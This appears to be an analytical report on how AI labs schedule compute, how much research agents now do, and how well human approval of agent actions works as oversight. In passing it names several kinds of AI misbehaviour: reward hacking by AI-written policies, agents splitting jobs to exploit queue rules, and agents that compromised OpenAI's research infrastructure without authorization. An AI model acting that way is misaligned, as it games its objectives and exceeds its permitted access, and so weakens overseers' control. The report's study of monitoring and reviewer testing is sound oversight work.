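The scoring rule determines how tightly Borg packs the machines. Google's first rule tended to spread tasks out, which left every machine some room for a surge in load but left few with enough space for a large task. The opposite rule, tight packing, fills each machine as full as possible, which causes trouble when someone underestimates what a task needs. Google settled on a hybrid that packed machines 3 to 5 percent more efficiently than tight packing.

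If the chosen machine is too full, Borg preempts other tasks, killing the least important first and returning them to the queue. A preempted task could then preempt a slightly less important one, and so on. To prevent these chains, Google barred production tasks, which run its main services, from preempting one another.

Google also adjusts the size of jobs while they run. People tend to request too much memory because Borg may kill a task that exceeds its limit. Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020), in *Autopilot*, describe software that sets these limits from past use. One of its methods gives older measurements less weight. For memory, the formula is

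weight = 2^(−age in hours ÷ 48)

so a four-day-old measurement counts a quarter as much as a new one.

Jobs that used Autopilot left 23 percent of their reserved resources unused, compared with 46 percent for jobs whose limits people set. At those rates, a job that uses 77 gigabytes of memory would reserve 100 gigabytes with Autopilot and about 143 without it. By 2020, Autopilot jobs accounted for more than 48 percent of resource use across Google's fleet. Users chose whether to turn Autopilot on and could set upper and lower bounds for the limits it set. Their quotas still capped the total they could reserve.

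### How Meta ranks training jobs

Meta built a scheduler called MAST for AI training. Researchers there used to choose a data center region themselves, and some regions had long queues while others had idle machines. Choudhury, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *MAST* that all training jobs now join one global queue. When a job reaches the front, schedulers in the suitable regions each produce a plan for running it, and MAST picks the best one.

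A job's place in the queue depends mainly on its team. Each team has a quota and a priority, and the priorities are "manually assigned based on business priorities." A team that has used up its quota can still submit jobs, but they drop to the lowest priority. MAST breaks ties with a credit score:

credit = *a* × (waiting time, up to a cap) + *b* × (1 − team's recent use ÷ all teams' recent use)

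Engineers can adjust the weights *a* and *b*. If *b* is zero, the job that has waited longest goes first, at least until it reaches the cap. If *a* is zero, the team that has used the least compute recently goes first.

Meta used seven priority levels. About 39 percent of workloads were in the top three and 54 percent in the fourth. These are percentages of workloads, not chips, so they don't show how much hardware the few most important training runs used.

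### Three jobs and 16 chips

The ranking of jobs matters more for influence than the choice of machines. Suppose a lab has two machines with eight chips each, and three jobs arrive together: an update to a product's model, a research experiment and a safety test. Each needs eight chips for ten hours, so one must wait, and the ranking determines which.

The lab could run each job on a single machine or split it across both. Splitting makes the chips exchange data over a slower connection, which in this example lengthens each job to 12 hours.

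| Priority order | Placement | Product update finishes | Experiment finishes | Safety test finishes | Chip-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, experiment, safety | One machine per job | Hour 10 | Hour 10 | Hour 20 | 240 |
| Product, safety, experiment | One machine per job | Hour 10 | Hour 20 | Hour 10 | 240 |
| Product, experiment, safety | Split across machines | Hour 12 | Hour 12 | Hour 24 | 288 |

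Changing the priority order makes the experiment wait instead of the safety test, and the lab uses the same amount of compute. Changing the placement rule delays every job and wastes 48 chip-hours, but the safety test still runs last. Under the first priority order, the safety test might never run if new product updates kept arriving, even if the scheduler placed jobs efficiently.

Placement can still affect whose jobs have to wait. Suppose two four-chip jobs arrive at two empty eight-chip machines, followed by a job that needs all eight chips on one machine. A rule that spreads jobs out puts one small job on each machine, so the large job has to wait even though eight chips are idle. A rule that fills one machine first lets all three run. If only one team runs large jobs, the choice of rule matters a lot to that team. But filling one machine first helps that team without taking chips from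 anyone else, whereas moving a team up the priority order usually pushes another team down.

### What cluster traces leave out

Borg records every job submission, what happens to each task, and the resources each task uses. Google uses these records to charge teams, investigate failures and plan purchases. It also published a month of records from May 2011 as a trace that outside researchers can study.

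This kind of trace shows each job's user, its priority, the resources it requested and used, and whether Borg evicted it. Researchers have mostly used such data to look for waste. *10 Observations on Google Cluster Trace + 2 Measures for Cluster Utilization Enhancement* (2015), for example, combined the trace's job and task tables to look for ways to use the machines more fully. Researchers could use the same tables to see whose work Borg interrupted most often, which is closer to a measure of influence.

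Most importantly, the records omit whether a person or a program decided to submit the job. Programs were submitting jobs to Borg long before anyone had an AI agent. Verma and colleagues write that commands to Borg usually come from other jobs, monitoring systems, or a tool that people type into. MapReduce, Google's system for processing large datasets, had a controller that submitted jobs automatically. If a job has an engineer's name on it, the engineer may have submitted it by hand, or a program they wrote months earlier may have submitted it.

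AI agents make this ambiguity more serious. In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) found that agents and people shared accounts on a Harvard cluster, so account names couldn't distinguish them. They also monitored the computers from which users submit jobs and traced each process to either a known agent program or a person's typing session. This shows what issued a command but not who made the decision. A researcher might have told the agent exactly which job to run, or given it a broad goal and left it to choose the jobs.

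Scheduler records also leave out how a team got its quota. Google allocates quota outside Borg, so the records can show that a job ran at production priority but not who granted that priority or which other teams asked for it. The records also don't include projects like Andrew Dai's image model, which Dai abandoned, not expecting to get the compute.

### AI-written scheduling rules

Google has used AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, to write part of Borg's placement rule. AlphaEvolve starts with a program and a way to score it. Language models generate changes to the code, automated tests score each new version, and the best versions become the basis for further changes. For Borg, Google scored the candidates in a simulator that used past workloads from its data centers, then tested the best one on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't used in its search.

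The resulting rule fits on one line. If a task would take a fraction *c* of a machine's free processing power and a fraction *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and Borg favors the machine with the highest score. The last two terms are smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favors machines where the task would use up processing power and memory in proportion.

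Suppose a task needs two processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. One machine has ten processors and 40 gigabytes free, so *c* and *m* are both 0.2 and the score is −2.4. Another has four processors and 80 gigabytes free, so *c* is 0.5, *m* is 0.1 and the score is −5.8. Borg would favor the first machine. On the second, the task would leave only two processors for 72 gigabytes of memory, and much of that memory could be stranded, meaning no job could use it because the processors had run out.

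According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the scheduling rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide compute. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. The 0.7 percent figure shouldn't be applied to Google's roughly 5 million H100e of AI chips, because the rule considers only processors and memory.

The formula has no term for the job's owner, priority or purpose. It ranks only machines that Borg has already identified as suitable for the task. AlphaEvolve therefore helped Google fit more work onto its machines, but Google's existing priorities and quotas still determine the order in which waiting jobs get the extra capacity.

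AlphaEvolve's later uses at Google have also mostly been about efficiency. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from a year later, describes better rules for managing cached data, database improvements and chip design work, but no new rule for scheduling jobs. In July 2026, Google made the system available to all its cloud customers, who supply a starting algorithm and their goals, as Beyer (2026) explains in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*.

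Other researchers have applied similar methods to decisions that cloud customers make. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) looked at when a customer with a deadline should use cheap but interruptible Spot machines. Its AI-written policy saved an average of 7 percent more than the best published method. A follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), reported an average improvement of 6 percent and up to 35 percent on individual workloads. Both papers tested their policies in simulation.

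Some experimental systems let AI change more than placement. *Autopoiesis* (2026) describes a system in which a language model rewrites the scheduling policy while a cluster is serving other models to users. In one test, the new policy gave each model the type of chip that suited it best and required at least one group of chips to stay running for every model. The second rule was meant to eliminate unworkable plans quickly, but it also guarantees some service to the users of an unpopular model, a choice that a manager might have wanted to make.

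Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Layer Evolutionary Scheduling for Machine Learning Jobs in Multi-Cluster Environments*, go further by having software learn the formula that ranks waiting jobs. The software generates many formulas, recombines them and keeps those that perform best. In the three-job example, such a formula could determine whether the safety test runs before the experiment. People would still choose how to measure performance. Here the measure includes short waits, and some waits count more than others. Whoever sets those weights influences the ranking, but may not be able to tell from the formula how it will treat a particular team.

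### Does automated scheduling reduce human influence?

Automated scheduling can help carry out people's decisions about which work gets priority. When Meta's researchers chose regions by hand, the most overloaded region had 2.63 times as much high-priority demand as it had chips, so it could meet only about 38 percent of that demand at once, even if it ran nothing else. MAST, which automated the choice of region, brought the ratio down to 0.98. Meta's managers still assigned the priorities, and the software followed them more closely than researchers had when choosing regions separately.

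People at these companies also control much of what the software works with, so they can have influence over compute without choosing the machine for each task. At Meta, leaders approve a hardware plan before teams receive new capacity, according to @Scale's *Meta Capacity Planning for AI Training Hardware*. Google's administrators can delete or change any job in a Borg cluster.

The worry about lost influence is stronger where software sets the quotas, priorities or objectives. When Autopilot raises a job's memory limit, Borg may have to kill other users' less important tasks to make room. This is a mild case, because people set the priorities that Borg uses to choose which tasks to kill, and users can override Autopilot's limits.

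Setting the objective also gives people less control if the written objective differs from what they want. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) reports that AI-written policies can fit the test too closely, and that several studies found reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing what its designers intended. Writing a good objective also takes a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve in mathematics, found that experts spent many months refining the goals and constraints they gave the system.

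People who still make all the decisions can lose influence if they can't predict what their changes will do. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a manager who can edit the priority table but can't foresee the result has formal authority but little real authority. Companies have taken some precautions. Google's engineers can load a cluster's state into a simulator that runs the real Borg code and check whether a proposed change would evict important jobs. Google preferred AlphaEvolve's short formula to a neural network partly because engineers could read it and predict what it would do. Meta chose one of its data placement methods partly because engineers could see why it moved each piece of data.

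A simulator can't easily predict how users will respond to a new rule. Borg's users bought more quota than they needed, to protect themselves against future shortages. Zheng and colleagues warn that if a cluster gave priority to short trial jobs, an agent could cut a long computation into five-minute pieces to get ahead in the queue. A rule meant to help people test their code would then favor users who disguised large jobs. Agents could find and exploit such loopholes much faster than human users, without any change to the priority table.

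No company has publicly documented a deployed system in which AI sets teams' quotas, their priorities or the scheduler's objectives without human approval. Of the AI-driven systems for running workloads that Shen and colleagues reviewed, only AlphaEvolve was reported to be used in production, and its rule for Borg just ranks machines. Shen and colleagues don't claim to cover every paper, and companies have little reason to publish how they rank their own teams. Public evidence therefore indicates that AI has improved how at least one very large company packs jobs onto its machines. As far as outsiders can tell, letting AI decide whose jobs matter most is still confined to research.

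## Usage data on AI agents that start and run workloads

Scheduler records show whose account launched a job, but usually not whether a person or an AI agent decided to launch it. AI developers can also examine what their agents wrote and did, and OpenAI and Anthropic published several measurements based on such records in 2026. At both companies, agents do a large and growing share of the hands-on research, while people still choose most of the goals. However, most of these measurements count working time, text or tasks rather than how many chips the agents' jobs occupied.

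### A task list for AI research

Measuring how much AI research agents do requires a list of the tasks the research involves. O\*NET, the database economists normally use for this, covers about 1,000 American jobs but describes them too broadly. One of its tasks for computer scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could cover almost any of their work.

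Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) proposes a narrower list of over 60 tasks in six phases. "Decide" covers what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. "Design" produces research ideas and specifications, and "Build" produces code and datasets. "Run" includes training, testing and serving models, and looking after the hardware. The last two phases are "Analyze" and "Communicate." Epoch AI rates how much it thinks current AI systems automate each task.

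| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up | Work much as before |
| 2, "assists" | Speeds up parts of the task | Do most of the steering and review everything |
| 3, "collaborates" | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and combine the parts |
| 4, "leads" | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
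| 5, "autonomous" | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

The same rating can mean very different things for human influence, depending on the task. If AI leads the monitoring of a training run, an agent watches for faults and a person approves the repairs. If AI leads the allocation of compute, an agent works out how to divide the chips and a person approves the division, perhaps without knowing the alternatives. The size of a rise in the average rating over all 60 tasks therefore doesn't show whether people still make the most important decisions.

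Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective." It also warns that the list describes how people do research today, so it could miss progress AI systems make in other ways.

### Working time at OpenAI

OpenAI used Epoch AI's phases to analyze its own agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), until June, agents in its research organization worked fewer total hours than people did. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor, or about 25 hours, which is roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work. The median researcher was using over $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used over $7,000.

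OpenAI categorized the agents' output and measured each category in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model produces. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

The small share of tokens used for planning fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. But it is weak evidence for that statement, because plans are short. If an agent chose the next project in a 200-word memo and then wrote 200,000 words of code to carry it out, planning would make up only about 0.1 percent of its output.

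The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. It rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that OpenAI's spending on compute has roughly tripled each year and Anthropic's has quadrupled. If compute tripled and experiments stayed the same size, each person could run three times as many without help from agents.

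It is hard to separate the two causes because one encourages the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab has more reason to buy compute when AI speeds up its researchers, since they have more ideas to test. Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If agents quadruple a lab's effective labor, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. If the lab also quadruples its research compute, progress becomes four times as fast. Executives who decide to buy that compute are therefore partly responsible for the extra experiments, even if agents write and launch every one.

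People also intervene while agents are working. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. In the rest, an agent did the equivalent of at least half a day's work without intervention. Clarifying an instruction presumably counts the same as canceling an expensive job, so the figure doesn't measure how much people changed. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which suggests that agents can use a company's machines in ways nobody authorized.

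### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee agents and how the company allocates compute. It estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

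*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did these tasks, and a separate Claude model then rated how automated they were on Epoch AI's scale. Over 90 percent of the work scored 3 or higher, and none scored 5. Most of it was at level 3, where people still direct the work closely.

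Epoch AI's definition of leading research requires much less than the phrase usually means, which is deciding where the research goes. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, uses the usual meaning when describing the risk of AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Under Epoch AI's definition, Claude could lead every task in a training project even if people had chosen the project's goal, size and budget. The 26 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that Claude chose a quarter of Anthropic's projects or controlled a quarter of its chips.

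At level 4, human influence depends on supervision, and agents now produce more than people can comfortably read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, agents in interactive use worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees build tools to keep track of the agents. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 covers only its research organization, so the two figures don't show that Anthropic delegates more.

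Software does much of the checking at Anthropic. IT之家 reports that one system examined over a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another checks finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week. People review the 50 or so with the highest priority, which is about one in 2,000. Fama and Jensen treated monitoring as a check on the people who propose and carry out projects. At Anthropic, people do the last part of the monitoring, after software has selected almost all of what they review.

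### Planning and execution

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks more directly at who makes decisions. It covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or Claude. It also separated planning decisions (what to do and what counts as finished) from execution decisions (how to do it).

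On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. For example, if a lawyer asks for a program that finds missing clauses in contracts, choosing which clauses to look for is a planning decision, and choosing the programming language is an execution decision.

The split is weaker evidence of human control over compute than it first appears, because the classifier counts choosing which commands to run as execution. On a cluster, one command can launch a job on hundreds of chips. A researcher might decide to compare two training methods and leave Claude to choose how many versions to test, how large to make them and when to stop. The researcher would have made the main planning decision, but Claude's execution decisions would largely determine how much compute the comparison used.

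Anthropic also counted the actions Claude took after each instruction, such as reading a file or running a program. Claude took about 10 on average. It took about eight when users made over 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80 percent of the planning decisions.

Users can keep control even when an agent takes more actions per instruction. Users whom the classifier rated as experts in the task set off 12 actions with each instruction, while novices set off five. Novices' sessions reached a verified success, such as passing a test, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users with at least intermediate expertise. Experts probably get more work from each instruction because they know how to ask for what they want. Aghion and Tirole would say that such users have real authority even while an agent does most of the work.

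The study leaves out non-interactive use, where nobody is typing instructions and agents are most likely to start jobs by themselves. It also can't easily show who shaped a choice. If Claude suggests three plans and the user picks one, the user has decided, but only among Claude's options.

### One decision, many experiments

A single human decision can authorize a long series of experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Agents then proposed ideas, designed every experiment, tested the ideas and shared their findings.

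The score measured how much of a gap each approach closed:

gap closed = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The gap was the difference between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 percent, a result of 70 percent would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of it in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

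Suppose one executive approved a much larger project of this kind, with thousands of agents. A count of decisions would include one by a person and perhaps millions by agents, even though the person chose the question that all the agents worked on. How much the executive controlled would depend on what the approval specified. Approving 10,000 agents for four days would limit the workload, but approving work until the problem was solved would let any person or agent able to launch more agents determine the amount of compute.

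### Why labs may let AI choose experiments

Labs have an economic reason to hand the choice of experiments to AI models as well. Suppose a model chose experiments so well that the lab learned twice as much from each chip-hour as it would with a human expert choosing. The research team's 800 chips in the imaginary cluster would then be as productive as 1,600 chips with the expert in charge. A manager who insisted on human choices would in effect give up 800 chips, when researchers at Google and OpenAI already compete for scarce chips.

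A test that Anthropic runs regularly suggests that models are quickly getting better at deciding what to try next. The company gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude changes the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

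People set the goal and the measure of success for that test in advance. Anthropic reports that Claude still performs much worse than people at choosing goals, but can match or beat skilled researchers at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

Anthropic also tested smaller choices. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, then asked several models what they would have done next. The judge was a Claude model that could see how the session ended. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the person could have done better, which favors the models, so the improvement between models is better evidence than either percentage.

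If people keep only the choice of goals, they may still have a lot of influence over research. But Anthropic points out that most progress in AI comes from many small steps, such as making a model larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If big decisions are rare, those small steps use most of the experimental compute. People would then have fairly good control over the direction of research but much less over the day-to-day use of the chips.

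### Tokens, tasks and chip-hours

An agent needs chips to run its own model, and it can also launch jobs on other chips. Token counts and inference spending reflect the first use but can leave out almost all of the second, because an agent may need only a few lines of code to start a huge job.

Counting jobs has the opposite problem because most jobs are small. Suppose people at the imaginary lab start one training run that uses 2,000 chips for 60 days. Over the same period, agents use the 800-chip quota for experiments that each take 64 chips for 12 hours.

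| Who starts the jobs | Number of jobs | Share of jobs | Chip-hours | Share of chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1,500 | 99.9% | 1.15 million | 29% |
| People | 1 | 0.1% | 2.88 million | 71% |

Suppose an agent starts many small experiments and people start one training run that uses most of the compute. Counting jobs would make it look as if people had almost stopped deciding what to run, even though they decided how most of the compute was used. If the agent had started the training run and people had started the experiments, the count would overstate people's role instead.

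IT之家 reports that Anthropic recorded how it divided its compute between AI development and safety research during one week in July 2026. Such a record doesn't show who chose the jobs. Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so its share of compute is a poor measure of the company's overall effort on safety.

The companies chose all these measures, and their own models did much of the grading. OpenAI and Anthropic both have reasons to present their agents as capable and their staff as firmly in charge. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

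Outside evaluators can help, within limits. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore must rely on METR's judgment for much of the assessment.

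Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every workload with its chip-hours, type and user. Their example log includes a research job of 96,000 chip-hours under the username "mchen." Such a log would show how much compute the job used, which the published data on agents do not. But agents on the Harvard cluster that Zheng and colleagues studied shared accounts with people. If an agent had chosen and launched the job from mchen's account, the row could look the same as if mchen had done so.

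## Studies of how people approve what machines propose

A company whose agents share accounts with its staff could require a person to approve every job before it runs. Each job in the log would then have the name of someone who could have refused it. But clicking "approve" can take just a second, and it is good evidence of a human decision only if the person would have refused a bad job.

### Approval in everyday use

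By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, but users could turn these requests off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times did so in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. A turn is the work Claude does after one instruction. Anthropic thinks the difference arises because beginners check each step beforehand, while experienced users watch Claude work and step in. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical context, so many of these users were paying attention. However, experienced users may also take on harder tasks,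 which would need more interruptions even if they watched no more closely than beginners.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them. They seem to have examined plans more closely than single commands, although Claude may simply revise a rejected plan and propose it again.

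Anthropic took the 97 percent as a sign that many users were approving out of habit. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default on several subscription plans. In this mode, software checks Claude's actions and blocks those that look dangerous, so most commands run without human approval. Such a change would sharply reduce the count of human approvals, even if most of the lost approvals had little value.

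### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured it in 28 people who work in pathology. Participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images without AI help. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

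| Result | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgments that changed to match wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

An expert's judgment counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold that matters for DNA testing. The AI system made the experts more accurate on average, but in about 7 percent of assessments, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer that agreed with it. Time pressure didn't make these errors more common, but it made them larger.

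The 7 percent could understate or overstate the effect of wrong advice. It is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so experts must have switched to the AI's wrong answer in more than 7 percent of the cases where it gave one. But some experts might have changed their answers on a second look without any advice.

Other experiments found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Accuracy among inexperienced radiologists fell from 80 to 20 percent.

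People can also distrust machines too much. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in only 9 percent of trials but discounted correct advice about 45 percent of the time. Frequent refusals therefore don't prove good judgment either.

### Bad requests among good ones

Approving an agent's action differs slightly from taking its advice, because the reviewer doesn't have to produce an answer. Three experiments from 2026 mixed bad requests with good ones.

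Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. About 17 percent refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also used the result to support a change to its product.

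*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers judge an agent's requests better when they have more information. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them bad. Some saw only a short description of the action, while others saw the user's original instruction and a statement of what the action would do, linked to the earlier steps.

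*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or deny every action.

| Experiment | What reviewers saw | Bad requests refused | Good requests approved | Time per decision |
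|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ordinary permission requests | 14% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues | Short description | 45% | 92% | 16 seconds (median) |
| Hossain and colleagues | Organized evidence | 76% | 86% | 33 seconds (median) |
| Yan | Plain description of every action | 60% | 94% | About 8 seconds (average) |

These percentages show that people can tell good requests from bad ones and that better information helps, though it also made Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refuse slightly more of the good requests. The percentages come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the reviewers.

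Another of Yan's groups set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions the assistant asked about, compared with 40 percent in the group without rules. Overall, the group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of these actions but felt no less in control. Asking reviewers whether they feel in control is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they refuse.

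### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose agents at the imaginary lab submit 1,000 experiments, of which ten are bad. One reviewer has stopped reading and rejects ten at random. Another reads everything and rejects exactly the ten bad ones. Both approve 99 percent of the experiments, but the first approves 9.9 bad ones on average and the second approves none.

The overall rate is

approval rate = (1 − *q*) × *g* + *q* × *b*

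where *q* is the fraction of proposals that are bad, *g* is the fraction of good proposals the reviewer approves, and *b* is the fraction of bad ones the reviewer approves. If *q* is 1 percent, reducing *b* from 55 to 24 percent, as in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, lowers the approval rate by only 0.3 percentage points. The rate hardly depends on what the reviewer does with bad proposals, which is what matters most.

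A reviewer who has stopped reading does no harm while every proposal is good, as with Davidson's faithful AI systems. But the reviewer would also approve everything if the proposals got worse, so no one could detect the decline from the approval rate.

Planting deliberately bad proposals separates the two reviewers quickly. If the lab planted 20, the careless reviewer would refuse an average of 0.2 proposals and the careful one nearly all 20. Real reviewers are less extreme. Suppose an attentive reviewer refuses 80 percent of planted proposals and an inattentive one refuses 14 percent, like Anthropic's testers. A single refusal multiplies the odds that the reviewer is attentive by 0.80 ÷ 0.14, or about six. An approval multiplies them by 0.20 ÷ 0.86, or about a quarter. The lab would also have to check that the reviewer approves good proposals, since someone who refused everything would also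 refuse all the planted ones.

The planted flaws also have to resemble the mistakes that matter. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Participants corrected 82 percent of simple slips, such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. A manager might catch a request for 8,000 chips from an 800-chip quota but fail to notice that a proposed experiment couldn't answer the question it was designed for.

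Time per decision is weaker evidence of a real review. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they got it right or wrong, although those who took longer over the whole task missed somewhat fewer errors after adjustment for other factors. A very short time can still rule out a real review, since nobody can read a 20-page plan in four seconds. But someone can leave the plan open for an hour without reading it, so a long time doesn't show that they reviewed it.

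Changes made before approval can show how far a person's own view affected the result. Rosbach and colleagues describe a standard measure of this:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment)

Suppose the head of research would give a project 1,000 chips, then reads an agent's proposal for 2,000 and approves 1,800. The weight of advice is 800 ÷ 1,000, or 0.8. A weight of 1 would mean adopting the agent's figure. Using a variant of this measure, Rosbach and colleagues found an average of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Moving about halfway toward good independent advice can be sensible, so the measure shows how much the advice influenced the reviewer but not whether the reviewer was right to follow it. It also requires reviewers to write down their own view before they see the proposal, which companies may rarely ask them to do.

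Without a record of what people thought before they saw a machine's proposal, researchers can count edits and comments, but these are ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that developers merged code changes co-written with AI faster, and with fewer recorded comments, than changes written by people alone. The code may have been better, or the reviewers may have looked less closely. Salerno and colleagues conclude from their own interviews and survey that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because some may come from fatigue.

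### From commands to training runs

Approving a two-month training run on 2,000 chips is very different from approving a command, so applying these results to training runs takes some guesswork. There are good reasons to expect closer review. An executive may see 40 large proposals a year rather than 50 requests in one session, and has a budget and a reputation to protect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did a task from their own job than in studies where online workers judged something they had no stake in. The 14 percent refusal rate among Anthropic's testers is therefore probably too pessimistic for training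 runs.

But a training run is harder to judge than a command, because its flaws are more likely to resemble the conceptual errors that most of Beck and colleagues' participants missed. The executive may also depend on an agent's summary of earlier experiments, and even a good summary doesn't always help. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with the organized evidence, the same number as with a plain log of events.

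The small number of large runs makes approval rates even less useful. A reviewer who rejects one proposal in 20 on average would still have about a 13 percent chance (0.95⁴⁰) of approving all 40 proposals in a year. Planting fake proposals would also take up a lot of staff time, since several senior people might spend days on each. A lab could instead plant an error in the evidence for a real proposal and reveal it before the run starts.

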